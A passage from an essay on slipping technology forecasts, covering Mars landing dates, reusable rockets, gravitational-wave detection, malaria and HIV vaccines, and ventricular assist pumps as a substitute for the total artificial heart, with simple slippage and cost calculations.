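| 2017 | 2024 | 7 |
| 2020 | 2026 | 6 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 7 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 4 |
| July 2026 | 2031 to 2033 | 5 to 7 |

From 2011 to 2026 the date moved about 11 years in 15, a slippage rate of 0.73. With six years left, the formula gives

6 / (1 − 11/15) = 22.5 years,

or a landing around 2049. Using the ends of his latest range instead gives 2041 or 2061.

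Musk's target dates were 4 to 12 years away when he announced them, and the official ones were 12 to 31 years away. A short deadline suits a company that wants its engineers to hurry. Presidents have had a different incentive, since every date they set for Mars fell well after they would have left office, and someone else would have had to pay for the expensive years. Kennedy, by contrast, gave NASA less than nine years to reach the Moon.

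Musk's rate looks better than NASA's, but his date for the first uncrewed landing has slipped much faster. Fortune (2016) reported that in June 2016 he planned to send an uncrewed Dragon capsule in 2018. Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reported that in December 2026 he hoped to land an uncrewed Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, in five or six years. The date slipped about 14 years in ten and a half, or 1.3 years per year, though the milestone also became harder because Starship is far larger than the capsule. In 2016 Musk planned seven years between the first uncrewed flight and the first people on Mars, but by 2024 he planned only two. He kept the crewed date from slipping faster partly by cutting the time to learn from uncrewed landings.

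### From Mars to the Moon

In January 2025, Musk wrote that "the Moon is a distraction" (quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*). In February 2026, he announced that SpaceX had made a lunar city its priority. According to *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026), his reasons were that a city on the Moon might take less than ten years, while one on Mars might take more than 20, and that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days. He still expected to start on the Martian city in five to seven years.

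SpaceX had also promised NASA a lunar lander, originally for 2024, and was running late. Reuters reported that the company told investors it was aiming for an uncrewed Moon landing in March 2027. Kommersant reports that by December, Musk expected Starship to land on the Moon in late 2028. If he meant the same landing, the date had slipped by about 20 months in the space of ten months, so choosing the nearer destination has not yet made the company's dates more reliable.

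The rocket did make progress. Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and released its satellites, although SpaceX ended the flight early for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, judged that it still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly complete Moon or Mars missions. SpaceX has also announced a weaker version of the goal, a two-year crewed flight past Mars without stopping. Wicho (2026), in *SpaceX anuncia la primera (e inverosímil) misión tripulada de un Starship*, notes that this flight has no date.

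### What a landing needs

SpaceX has paid for a very large rocket. Much of the rest of the mission exists only as designs or small experiments.

Landing is difficult because the air on Mars is thick enough to heat an arriving ship but too thin to stop it. Its density is about a sixtieth of the Earth's at ground level, and gravity is 0.38 times as strong. A load under a parachute falls at a steady speed proportional to the square root of gravity divided by air density, so on Mars it falls

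√(0.38 × 60) ≈ 4.8

times as fast. A parachute that lowers a capsule at 8 metres a second on Earth would let it hit Mars at nearly 140 km/h. Rockets have to do the rest. The heaviest object anyone has landed there, the Perseverance rover, weighs about one tonne, whereas the crewed lander that North American Rockwell designed for NASA in 1968 weighed 30 to 49 tonnes. Von Braun's plan of the 1950s used winged gliders, which would have needed much denser air. Nobody knew how thin the air was until a probe flew past in 1965.

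Radiation is a problem for the whole journey. A detector that travelled with the Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day in space and 0.65 on the ground. For a year of travel and 500 days on the surface, the dose is

365 × 1.8 + 500 × 0.65 ≈ 980 millisieverts.

NASA limits its astronauts to 600 in a career.

The crew also needs food, water and air for up to three years. Benton Clark, an engineer at Martin Marietta, estimated in 1978 that ten people would need 58 tonnes of supplies for 1,000 days, or 5.8 kilograms each per day. Recycling air and water can greatly reduce that amount, but the equipment must keep working for years with no deliveries of spare parts.

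To get home, the crew must first take off from Mars, which no spacecraft has done. Another 1978 study that Portree describes put the propellant for a crewed ascent vehicle at 13.9 tonnes. The study proposed making the propellant from Martian air and water, and estimated that this would take at least 400 days. So far, an experiment on Perseverance has made 122 grams of oxygen.

### Launch windows

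The Earth takes 365 days to go round the Sun and Mars takes 687. The planets therefore return to the same relative position every

1 / (1/365 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days,

or about 26 months. Ships can leave at other times, but they need far more propellant.

A ship that misses its launch window by a week must wait about 26 months for the next one. Planners usually aim to finish just before a window, so almost any delay postpones the launch by the full 26 months. If completion dates instead fell at random between windows, the windows would not lengthen delays on average. A three-month slip would make a ship miss its window in 3 cases out of 26 and wait 26 months, and would not delay the launch in the other 23, so the average delay would still be three months. Windows also slow down learning, because if an uncrewed ship crashes, engineers can't try a corrected design until the next window. Musk now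 hopes for an uncrewed landing in 2031 or 2032, and a crew that waited to see the result could leave in 2033 at the earliest.

### The 2019 study

In 2017 Congress ordered an independent study of a crewed Mars flight launching by 2033. In *Evaluation of a Human Mission to Mars by 2033*, Linck, Crane and colleagues (2019) examined NASA's plans for a 1,100-day trip to Mars orbit, with no landing. They found a 2033 launch infeasible even with an unlimited budget. A 2035 launch might be possible if funding grew with the economy, but with a high risk of delay. They considered 2037 the earliest feasible date, and 2039 more realistic if NASA ran into delays or budget shortfalls.

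The estimated total cost was $120.6 billion in 2017 dollars, including $33.7 billion that NASA had already spent. Much of the money was for rockets and capsules that NASA intended to build anyway, and the Mars flight itself added about $45 billion. The main new item was a ship called the Deep Space Transport. Its life-support system was still immature, and nobody had stored and transferred very cold propellants on the scale it needed. NASA planned to test the ship for a year near the Moon, but if the crew's health suffered, it would be too late to change the design without great expense.

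A flat budget would have given human spaceflight about $193 billion between 2019 and 2037, enough to cover the $184 billion that Linck and colleagues estimated for all its programmes, including lunar landings and early work on Mars surface equipment. The 5 per cent margin, with nothing set aside for overruns, was thin for a project of this kind. The schedule also assumed that NASA would begin developing the transport in 2024, but it did not.

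Hopes for 2033 continued after the study. The Space Review's *Mars 2033* describes a congressman, Ed Perlmutter, who held up a "2033: We Can Do This" bumper sticker at hearings.

### Too hard, or never funded?

Governments never tested most of their own dates for a Mars landing. When von Braun proposed a 1982 landing, he assumed that NASA's annual budget would rise to $7 billion by 1975. At the same meeting, NASA's head, Thomas Paine, said it might take $9 billion. NASA asked for $4.5 billion for 1971, but Nixon's budget gave it $3.38 billion. Saturn V production ended, and the government soon cancelled the nuclear rocket meant to push the ships to Mars. In a poll after the Moon landing, 53 per cent of Americans opposed a Mars mission and 39 per cent supported one.

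In 1989, President George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative, which also failed. NASA's planners estimated that a Moon base and a first Mars expedition would cost $258 billion, more than half of it a reserve for overruns. NASA's administrator had the cost section removed from their report and most copies shredded, but the figures leaked. Senator Al Gore said that the administration first needed "a mission to reality". Congress denied the administration's entire request for $216 million to start the program.

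The 1982 and 2019 dates therefore depended on funding, and quoting them as failed forecasts omits that condition. NASA said, in effect, that it could land a crew in 1982 for a certain price, but the mission was never funded. Portree thinks politics will shape an eventual mission at least as much as technology does, and the history he recounts is consistent with that view.

But the 1982 date would very probably have been missed even with the money. The planned voyage was to last 640 days, and by August 1969 nobody had spent more than 14 days in space. Linck and colleagues, with fifty more years of experience, thought that just reaching Mars orbit would take at least 18 years. SpaceX is also evidence that commitment is not enough. It has had the same leader since 2002 and a great deal of private money, but its dates have still slipped. It is an imperfect test, though, because most of its effort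 went into rockets and satellites, and in 2026 Musk changed his priorities much as a new president might.

The two explanations fit together. Technical difficulty makes the horizon long, and lack of work keeps it from getting shorter. Suppose that a landing needs 20 years of fully funded work, and that each year the government pays for a fraction f of a full year's work. After t years, 20 − ft years of work remain. An honest planner who assumes full funding from then on will have moved the date by t − ft years, so the slippage rate is

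s = 1 − f.

If the government pays for a quarter of each year's necessary work, the rate is 0.75. If it pays only for studies, the rate is 1, and Mars stays 20 years away however good the estimate was. A goal can therefore remain equally distant, as in the fusion joke, simply because few people are working towards it. The model is too simple to be used to infer funding from the dates, since planners may also become more optimistic or find a shorter route. For example, the rate of 0.6 since 1990 would imply that the United States has done 40 per cent of the necessary work each year, but it has plainly done much less.

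## Reusable orbital rockets and other goals that were met late

The launch costs that Musk blamed for keeping people from Mars were high partly because nearly every rocket flew only once, and its stages then fell into the sea or burned up in the atmosphere. By 1964, experts were forecasting reusable boosters, and in 1972 NASA promised a reusable vehicle that would be cheap to fly. No one reflew the booster of an orbital rocket, the large lower stage that does the first part of the climb, until 2017, and doing so didn't become routine until about 2020. Most of this goal was eventually met, unlike the artificial heart or the Mars landing.

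### The Shuttle's promises

In mid-1970 Max Hunter, an engineer at Lockheed, proposed a fully reusable rocket that would fly 95 times a year for about $350,000 a flight, or $7 per pound of cargo. The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* recounts his prediction that the Hilton family would build a hotel in orbit at $5 a pound.

NASA's own figures were less extravagant. In early 1972 it told the White House that it could develop the Space Shuttle for $5.15 billion and operate it for $7.7 million per flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that NASA reached such figures by assuming the Shuttle would carry every American scientific, commercial and military satellite, which would take 50 flights a year. White House budget staff knew that the studies behind this assumption were too optimistic. They also capped the development budget,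 so NASA gave up full reuse and chose solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop but more expensive to operate.

| | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | March 1978 | April 1981 |
| Flights a year | 50, later up to 60 | 9 at most |
| Preparing an orbiter to fly again | 10 working days | 67 days on average by late 1985 |
| Average cost of a flight (1992 dollars) | $50.3 million | $358.1 million in 1991 |

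The Shuttle first flew three years late after nine years of work, a slippage rate of one third, and its development cost only 15 per cent more than planned. That was quite punctual compared with the other goals. But NASA failed to operate the Shuttle as promised, and it responded mostly by lowering its target for flights per year, according to *Space Shuttle* (1991) by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits the US government for Congress. The planned maximum fell from 60 flights a year to 24, then to 16 after the Challenger accident of 1986, and then to 10. GAO calculated that NASA could manage only seven or eight unless it prepared the orbiters faster.

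Few flights meant expensive flights, because most of the cost was fixed. In GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993), the average flight costs $413.5 million, but cancelling one would have saved only $44.4 million. If NASA flew eight times a year, the fixed costs were about

8 × (413.5 − 44.4) ≈ $2,950 million a year.

Spreading the same costs over 50 flights gives

2,950/50 + 44.4 ≈ $103 million a flight,

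which is still twice the 1976 estimate in the table. The low flight rate therefore explains most of the overrun but not all of it, and 50 flights would have needed more orbiters and staff. These averages leave out about $30 billion of development. Counting everything, the policy researcher Roger Pielke projected $1.3 billion a flight over the Shuttle's lifetime, according to *Total Tally of Shuttle Fleet Costs Exceed Initial Estimates*.

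### Single-stage designs and the DC-X

The next attempts tried to reach orbit in a single stage, without dropping any parts on the way. In 1986 President Reagan announced the National Aero-Space Plane, which was to take off from a runway and reach orbit by the end of the 1990s. The government ended the project in the early 1990s without completing an aircraft. In 1996 NASA chose Lockheed Martin to build the X-33, a half-size prototype of a single-stage rocket that was supposed to cut launch costs tenfold. It was due to fly in March 1999. Its lightweight hydrogen tank failed in a ground test that November, and NASA cancelled the X-33 in 2001, after NASA and Lockheed Martin had spent more than $1.2 billion.

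Both designs had very little room for error. The speed that a rocket gains is

v = c × ln(m₀/m₁),

where c is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass at take-off and m₁ its mass when the engines stop. Reaching orbit takes about 9.3 km/s, including losses to gravity and drag. Hydrogen engines have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so a single-stage rocket can arrive with at most

e^(−9.3/4.4) ≈ 12 per cent

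of its take-off mass. That has to cover the tanks, engines, heat shield, landing gear and cargo. If the designers allow 11 per cent for the vehicle and 1 per cent for the cargo, a vehicle that comes out a tenth too heavy can carry nothing. The Aero-Space Plane was meant to get round this by taking oxygen from the air for much of the climb, but that required an engine that nobody had built.

McDonnell Douglas's DC-X, a much cheaper experiment, was closer to the eventual solution. Between 1993 and 1996 this small test rocket took off vertically, hovered and landed on its tail. It flew twelve times, once only 26 hours after the previous flight, before a landing leg failed to extend and it fell over and burned. It never went higher than about three kilometres, so its flights provided little evidence about returning from the edge of space.

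### Landing a booster

A two-stage rocket can bring back its lower stage, the booster, and throw the upper one away. A rocket about the size of SpaceX's Falcon 9 might have stages that hold 400 and 110 tonnes of propellant, weigh 25 and 4 tonnes empty, and have exhaust speeds of 3.0 and 3.4 km/s. The rocket equation shows that it can put 22 tonnes of cargo into orbit if both stages are thrown away, and about 17 tonnes, or 23 per cent less, if the booster keeps 40 tonnes of propellant for its return. Each tonne kept in the booster therefore reduces the cargo by about 130 kilograms. A tonne of heat shield or landing propellant on the upper stage reduces it by a full tonne, because all of it has to reach orbit.

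The descent was also a problem. A returning booster falls tail first at several times the speed of sound, and its engines have to restart while air rushes towards their nozzles. Few people had tested this, and it was unclear whether the engines would light or the stage would stay stable. NASA filmed some of SpaceX's descents because heavy Mars landers would need the same technique. A nearly empty Falcon 9 booster also can't hover, because a single engine at its lowest setting pushes harder than the booster weighs, so the engine has to bring it to a stop just as it reaches the ground.

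SpaceX first tried to recover its boosters with parachutes, in 2010, but the boosters broke up before the parachutes could open. In September 2013 a booster restarted its engines and survived re-entry, then spun out of control near the sea. In April 2014 another touched down gently on the water. In January 2015 a booster reached a landing ship but hit it too hard, and in April one landed on the ship and tipped over. On 21 December 2015 a booster landed upright at Cape Canaveral, about a year and a half later than SpaceX had hoped in 2013. SpaceX first reflew a booster on 30 March 2017.

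These trials were cheap because SpaceX ran them on flights that customers had already paid for. The booster would be lost after the upper stage separated unless it landed, so a crash cost little more than the landing equipment and some damage to the ship. SpaceX could therefore tolerate repeated public failures. The X-33 program had no paying cargo and only one vehicle, so a single failed tank was enough to stop it.

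Falcon boosters had landed 661 times by mid-September 2026, judging by Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026) of a launch whose planned landing would be the 662nd. Spaceflight Now also reported that one booster had made a record 37th flight in August. Falcon 9 flew 165 missions in 2025, according to Space Daily's *We tend to think reusable rockets are still experimental* (2026), whereas the Shuttle flew 135 in thirty years.

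SpaceX's own demand for launches made those numbers possible. The September launch was the 81st of the year for Starlink, its satellite internet network. NASA, by contrast, had counted on other people's satellites to fill the Shuttle, and after the Challenger accident about 80 per cent of the Shuttle's planned cargoes were cancelled or moved to other rockets. But Starlink can't explain the landings themselves, because SpaceX had been reflying boosters for two years when it began launching the network in 2019.

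### From recovery to cheap reuse

NASA recovered its orbiters too, but saved little money by it. After each flight, contractors inspected the main engines' bearings and turbines, replaced damaged heat tiles and waterproofed all 24,000 or so of them. A Falcon booster has flown again after nine days. Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (2026) reports that the booster's designers were aiming for ten flights without major refurbishment, but warns against comparing a booster too directly with an orbiter. The booster separates at less than a third of orbital speed, so each kilogram has less than a tenth as much energy to lose on the way down as a kilogram of orbiter.

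How much reuse saves depends on the number of flights. Suppose that the booster accounts for 60 per cent of the cost of a throwaway launch, roughly Musk's figure for Falcon 9, and that recovery and refurbishment add 10 per cent to each flight. With the 23 per cent loss of cargo from the example, the cost per kilogram compared with a throwaway rocket is

(0.4 + 0.6/n + 0.1) / 0.77

after n flights of the same booster.

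| Flights per booster | Cost per kilogram (throwaway rocket = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 37 | 0.67 |
| No limit | 0.65 |

Musk has said that reuse pays from the second or third flight, which fits these assumptions. Tory Bruno, when he ran the rival United Launch Alliance, put the break-even point at ten flights. On Musk's figures, the first few reflights bring most of the savings, and reuse can't cut the cost by more than about a third, however many flights there are, because each launch still destroys an upper stage.

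In 1972 NASA promised a Shuttle flight for $7.7 million, or about $60 million in today's money. It designed the Shuttle to carry about 29 tonnes, so the promise was roughly $2,000 a kilogram. In 2020 a SpaceX executive put the company's own cost for a Falcon 9 launch at $28 million, or about $35 million today. With 17.5 tonnes on board, that is also about $2,000 a kilogram. If the company's figure is right, SpaceX seems to have met NASA's cost target nearly fifty years after NASA set it, though the Falcon 9 carries no crew of its own and brings no cargo back. Customers pay more, about $4,000 a kilogram at the advertised price of around $70 million. Nobody is close to Hunter's $7 a pound, which would be about $130 a kilogram today.

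### Starship and the competitors

SpaceX is building Starship to be fully reusable, a goal NASA gave up in 1971. Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026) reported that one of the upper stage's six engines shut down early on the September flight, Starship's first to reach orbit. Each of the flight's 26 satellites has ten times the capacity of a previous-generation satellite, so together they added about as much capacity as nine or ten Falcon launches.

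On 14 November the launch tower's mechanical arms caught a returning Starship upper stage for the first time, after a flight of some 22 and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages, but the booster malfunctioned and came down in the sea (PBS News, *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster malfunction thwarts double catch attempt*, 2026). Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, counts three earlier booster catches, while Spaceflight Now counts four. That November was the first month in four years without a Starlink launch on a Falcon 9 (Wall, *A vision of the future*, 2026). Starship's upper stage has now been recovered, but it still has to fly again quickly and without expensive repairs, which the Shuttle's orbiter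 could not do.

Other companies are years behind, so the engineering is clearly still hard even though Falcon 9 has shown it can be done. Blue Origin announced New Glenn in 2016 and planned to fly it by 2020. The rocket reached orbit in January 2025, and the company landed a booster that November. On 28 May 2026 a New Glenn exploded during an engine test and damaged the company's only working launch pad. Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026) reported that in June Blue Origin still expected to fly again before the end of the year. By November the target was January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). In China, LandSpace's Zhuque-3 and the state-built Long March 12A both reached orbit on their first flights in December 2025, but lost their boosters in landing attempts.

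### Gravitational waves

Einstein predicted in 1916 that accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, ripples in space that very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected them. He had hung up large aluminium cylinders, two of them about a thousand kilometres apart, and recorded them vibrating at the same moment. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing, and by the mid-1970s few of them believed him.

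The physicist Kip Thorne bet a colleague in 1981 that someone would detect the waves by the end of the century, and lost. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), which Thorne helped to found, searched from 2002 to 2010 without success. It then installed better instruments, and on 14 September 2015 it recorded the collision of two black holes more than a billion light years away. The wave changed the length of LIGO's four-kilometre arms by

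10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m,

a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

Physicists could measure their progress toward detecting gravitational waves. Weber's cylinders could register a change in length of about one part in 10¹⁶. LIGO reached one part in 10²¹ in 2005, a 100,000-fold improvement in 36 years, so the smallest detectable change halved every 2.2 years on average. Astronomers could also estimate how sensitive a detector had to be. In 2010 the LIGO team and its European partners calculated that the original instruments would detect colliding neutron stars about once in fifty years, and the new ones about 40 times a year, with a range from 0.4 to 400. Anyone who trusted the middle of that range could have predicted success within a few years of the upgrade. Radio astronomers had already shown that a pair of orbiting stars was losing energy at the rate Einstein's theory predicted,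 so hardly anyone doubted that the waves existed, and the remaining work was mostly painstaking improvement of the detectors.

### Two vaccines

In August 1984, after scientists had isolated the gene for a protein on the malaria parasite's surface, the US Agency for International Development announced that a vaccine should be ready for use around the world within five years. In 2006 a group of funders and the World Health Organization (WHO) set a new target of 2015 for a first vaccine. In the 22 years between the two announcements, the target date had moved back 26 years, from 1989 to 2015. That is a slippage rate of about 1.2 years per year, and if it had continued, the goal would never have been met. European regulators gave a vaccine called RTS,S a favourable opinion in July 2015, and the WHO recommended it for children in October 2021, after pilot programmes in three African countries.

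RTS,S was weaker than the vaccine the planners wanted. They had asked for more than 50 per cent protection against severe malaria, lasting over a year, but in the main trial four doses prevented only about a third of cases over four years. A second vaccine, R21, which the WHO recommended in 2023, did better in its trials.

Researchers had created RTS,S in 1987, so most of the delay came from testing and improving it. In an early test in 1997, the vaccine protected six of seven volunteers who let infected mosquitoes bite them. Later trials in African children found much weaker protection, so efficacy did not rise steadily towards the target.

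HIV, by contrast, still has no vaccine. On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that American scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial in volunteers began in 1987, only about a year later than she had hoped, though people often quote her statement as a wildly wrong forecast of a finished vaccine. The promise that failed badly was President Clinton's 1997 call for a vaccine within ten years.

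The HIV vaccine trial that came closest to success involved 16,000 people in Thailand and reported 31 per cent fewer infections among those vaccinated in its 2009 results. Researchers adapted the vaccine for South Africa and tested it there, but stopped the trial in 2020 because the vaccine gave no protection. HIV mutates quickly and hides in the DNA of the cells it infects, and hardly anyone's immune system has cleared it unaided. With malaria, researchers knew by the 1970s that immunity was possible, because bites from irradiated mosquitoes had protected volunteers.

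### What a forecaster could have seen

| Goal | Date promised earlier | Date met | A sign of progress | Years from sign to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflying an orbital booster | 1978, with the Shuttle | 2017 | Soft landing on the sea, 2014 | 3 |
| Detecting gravitational waves | 2000, in Thorne's bet | 2015 | Estimates of detection rates, 2010 | 5 |
| Malaria vaccine | 1989 | 2021 | Six of seven volunteers protected, 1997 | 24 |
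| HIV vaccine | 2007 | Not met | 31 per cent fewer infections, 2009 | None after 17 |

The promised dates were little help in predicting when these goals would be met. A forecaster looking at reusable rockets in 2010 would have seen the Shuttle's costs and two cancelled successors, and SpaceX's dates were still slipping the year before it succeeded. The target date for a malaria vaccine did hold after 2006 if the European regulator's opinion counts as meeting the goal, but it was missed if the goal required the WHO's recommendation.

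Measurements were better guides to progress when the level needed for success was known. LIGO's sensitivity could be compared with a calculated threshold. On almost every attempt, Falcon 9's boosters got further before failing. They first broke up high in the air, then reached the sea, and then reached the landing ship. This progress gave about two years' notice of a landing, though it could not show that reuse would be cheap. Efficacy in small vaccine trials was a poor guide, because it preceded success by 24 years for malaria and may have been a false positive for HIV.

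Three of the four goals were chosen because they had been met, so the group is not evidence of a 75 per cent success rate. The signs were also chosen with the outcomes known. It is easy to find an encouraging early result for a goal that was later met, but failed projects had such results too. The X-33's new engine, for example, passed its ground tests while the tank was failing. Measuring how well such signs predict success would require a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. HIV is the only failure among the four, and that goal may still be met.

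## Substitutes and weaker versions that arrive first

People at risk of HIV can already protect themselves with drugs, including a twice-yearly injection that US regulators approved in 2025. These drugs are a substitute for an HIV vaccine, which does not yet exist. A substitute uses a different technology to meet the need behind a goal and so reduces demand for the original, as wide-body jets did for supersonic airliners. A weaker version meets some of the goal's conditions, and people sometimes count it as achieving the goal. Air taxis are a weaker version of the flying car, and people similarly argue about whether current AI systems count as AGI.

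Substitutes can delay the strict goal by drawing money away from it. In the simple model used above for Mars, a goal with 10 years of fully funded work left takes 10/f years if sponsors pay for a fraction f of each year's work. If a substitute takes half the money, f falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the wait grows from 20 years to 40.

A weaker version may not change how long the complete one takes to arrive, but it affects which arrival date people record. Suppose a developer promises a device for 2000, a partial version appears in 2005, and the complete one appears in 2030. Two historians who agree on these events can record delays of 5 and 30 years, depending on which version they count.

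Ventricular assist devices are both a substitute for the total artificial heart and a weaker version of it. They treat many patients who might otherwise have needed one, and journalists often call them artificial hearts. People's Daily Online's *Chinese-developed artificial heart advances into global markets* (2026) uses that name for the BrioVAD, a pump that leaves the patient's own heart in place.

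### From beating pumps to spinning ones

The first assist pumps imitated a ventricle. *Advancements in left ventricular assist devices to prevent pump thrombosis* describes a chamber with a valve at each end and a diaphragm that moved back and forth, driven by air or electricity, to fill and empty the chamber. Miller, Pagani and colleagues (2007) write in *Use of a continuous-flow device in patients awaiting heart transplantation* that these pumps were large and wore out, which limited their use.

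Continuous-flow pumps use a spinning rotor to move blood constantly in one direction, so they need no valves or diaphragm and can be much smaller. In the newest models, magnets hold the rotor in place, so it has no bearings to wear out. A cable through the skin still connects the pump to its batteries.

Three randomised trials cover this change.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
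| REMATCH, 2001 | 129 | Pulsing pump or drugs | 23% or 8% at two years |
| Continuous-flow trial, 2009 | 200 | Continuous-flow or pulsing pump | 58% or 24% at two years |
| MOMENTUM 3, 2019 and 2022 | 1,028 | Magnetic rotor or rotor on bearings | 58% or 44% at five years |

*Long-Term Use of a Left Ventricular Assist Device for End-Stage Heart Failure* (Rose, Gelijns and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of REMATCH, a trial of a pulsing heart pump as a permanent treatment. The trial randomly assigned 68 patients to the pump and 61 to the best available drugs. All were ineligible for a transplant, most often because of age. After one year, 52 per cent of the pump group were alive, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The two-year difference in the table could be due to chance, since few patients remained by then. Infection caused 41 per cent of the deaths in the pump group, and device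 failure another 17 per cent. No pump failed in the first year, but the chance of failure by the end of the second was 35 per cent. The trial showed that a pump could prolong life, but that this one was not permanent.

*Advanced heart failure treated with continuous-flow left ventricular assist device* (2009) reports the second trial, which gave 134 patients a continuous-flow pump and 66 a pulsing one. The patients with pulsing pumps did almost exactly as well as those in REMATCH eight years earlier, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the new pump rather than better care.

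*A fully magnetically levitated left ventricular assist device* (Mehra, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of MOMENTUM 3, a trial of two continuous-flow heart pumps made by Abbott, which also paid for the trial. It assigned 516 patients to the HeartMate 3, which has a magnetically levitated rotor, and 512 to the older HeartMate II. After two years, 76.9 per cent of the HeartMate 3 patients and 64.8 per cent of the HeartMate II patients were alive without a disabling stroke or an operation to replace or remove a faulty pump. Surgeons had replaced the pump in 2.3 per cent of the HeartMate 3 patients and 11.3 per cent of the HeartMate II patients.

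Survival alone did not differ significantly until later. The five-year figures come from Mehra, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Five-Year Outcomes in Patients With Fully Magnetically Levitated vs Axial-Flow Left Ventricular*. They are somewhat weaker evidence, because the researchers had to trace patients again after the original trial closed and obtained no later data on 59 of the 536 still using a pump at two years.

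### Current use and the newest pumps

The FDA approved the HeartMate 3 heart pump for lifelong use in October 2018. *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Intermacs 2025 Annual Report* (Nayak, Cascino and colleagues, 2025) covers 28,029 continuous-flow pumps implanted between 2015 and 2024. Survival among patients whose pumps had a magnetic rotor was 85.9 per cent at one year and 51.8 per cent at seven.

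Use of the pumps has not grown as survival has improved. Surgeons in the same registry implanted a record 3,198 pumps in 2019 (*The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Intermacs 2020 Annual Report*, 2021) but 2,517 in 2022 (*The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Intermacs 2023 Annual Report*, 2023), a fall of 21 per cent. A 2018 change in US transplant rules, which gave stable patients with pumps lower priority for donor hearts, probably contributed. After REMATCH, Columbia Magazine's *New Hope for Heart Failure Patients* suggested that pumps could extend as many as 100,000 lives a year. The registry averages about 2,800 implants a year, so even the weaker version has fallen far short of its supporters' hopes.

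Doctors also have fewer pumps to choose from. Medtronic stopped selling a rival pump in June 2021 (Medtronic, *HVAD™ performance tracker*). Chik (2026), in *How a ‘Chinese heart’ could get US blood pumping despite biotech decoupling*, describes the HeartMate 3 as the only assist pump on sale in the United States. European guidelines gave the HeartMate 3 their strongest recommendation for selected patients in August 2026, according to Hodson (2026), in *Abbott Technologies Included in Updated ESC Heart Failure Guidelines*.

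The BrioVAD may become a competitor. Its inventor, Chen Chen, earlier led an American team whose magnetic pump, Levacor, reached clinical trials but was too large and too hard to implant. When investors withdrew, he took the idea to Suzhou. More than 1,000 patients have received his company's pumps, over 100 of them in an American trial intended to show that the BrioVAD is no worse than the HeartMate 3. The trial plans to enroll more than 400 patients and follow them for two years, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Multicenter Trial Launched to Evaluate New LVAD Option for Advanced Heart Failure*.

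Other companies are trying to remove the cable or restore the pulse. *Fineheart pursues FIH study of Flowmaker fully implanted heart pump* (Alexander, 2025) reported that French regulators had authorised the first human study of an assist pump that fits entirely inside the body. CorWave announced that its first patient had received a donor heart after 84 days on its pump, whose undulating membrane preserves the pulse (CorWave, 2025). The company had enrolled all the patients for its feasibility study by October (CorWave, 2026), but both designs are still at an early stage.

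### What assist pumps took from the total heart, and gave back

The US artificial heart programme began to favour assist pumps long before they worked well. According to the Institute of Medicine's chronology, the programme shifted its emphasis to an implantable assist device in 1969, and an advisory committee gave left-sided pumps the highest priority in 1977. In 1988 the heart institute briefly cancelled work on the total artificial heart to pay for trials of assist pumps.

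US hospitals have used the substitute, a pump that supports only the left ventricle, far more often than the total artificial heart. Of 25,145 patients who received a long-term mechanical pump between 2006 and 2017, 18,539 received a continuous-flow pump for the left ventricle alone and 339 received a total artificial heart, a ratio of about 55 to 1, according to Kormos, Cowger and colleagues in *Society of Thoracic Surgeons Intermacs Database Annual Report*. Another 667 received a left-sided pump with a second device for the right ventricle, so about 4 per cent of all the patients had mechanical support for both sides.

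This probably understates the need for a total artificial heart. MOMENTUM 3, for example, excluded patients whose doctors expected them to need support for both ventricles, and some of these patients may receive no pump because none suits them. The substitute works for left-sided failure but leaves a smaller group without a good alternative.

But these pumps later helped the development of the total artificial heart by showing that people could live for years on continuous flow. *Longest Known Survivor With HeartMate II Continuous‐Flow Left Ventricular Assist System* (Chawa, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had used the same pump for 16 years. William Cohn and colleagues reasoned that if one rotor could support a ventricle, two could replace the heart.

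According to Bagley, the pumps in the researchers' animal experiments largely kept the flows to the lungs and body equal on their own, because a rotor at constant speed moves more blood when the pressure at its inlet rises. The researchers had expected this balance to be difficult to maintain. Small clots, which form routinely in the veins, were a worse problem because they jammed the right-hand pump. The right side of BiVACOR's rotor is shaped to let these clots pass.

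Daniel Timms thought of BiVACOR's single two-sided rotor independently, so the device was not simply an adapted assist pump. Still, it would have been a much stranger proposal if thousands of patients had not already been living with rotary assist pumps. Spending on those pumps delayed the total artificial heart in the short run but may have shortened the rest of the work. Nobody can say which effect was larger, since no comparable programme concentrated on the total heart throughout.

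### Quantum machines sold before error correction

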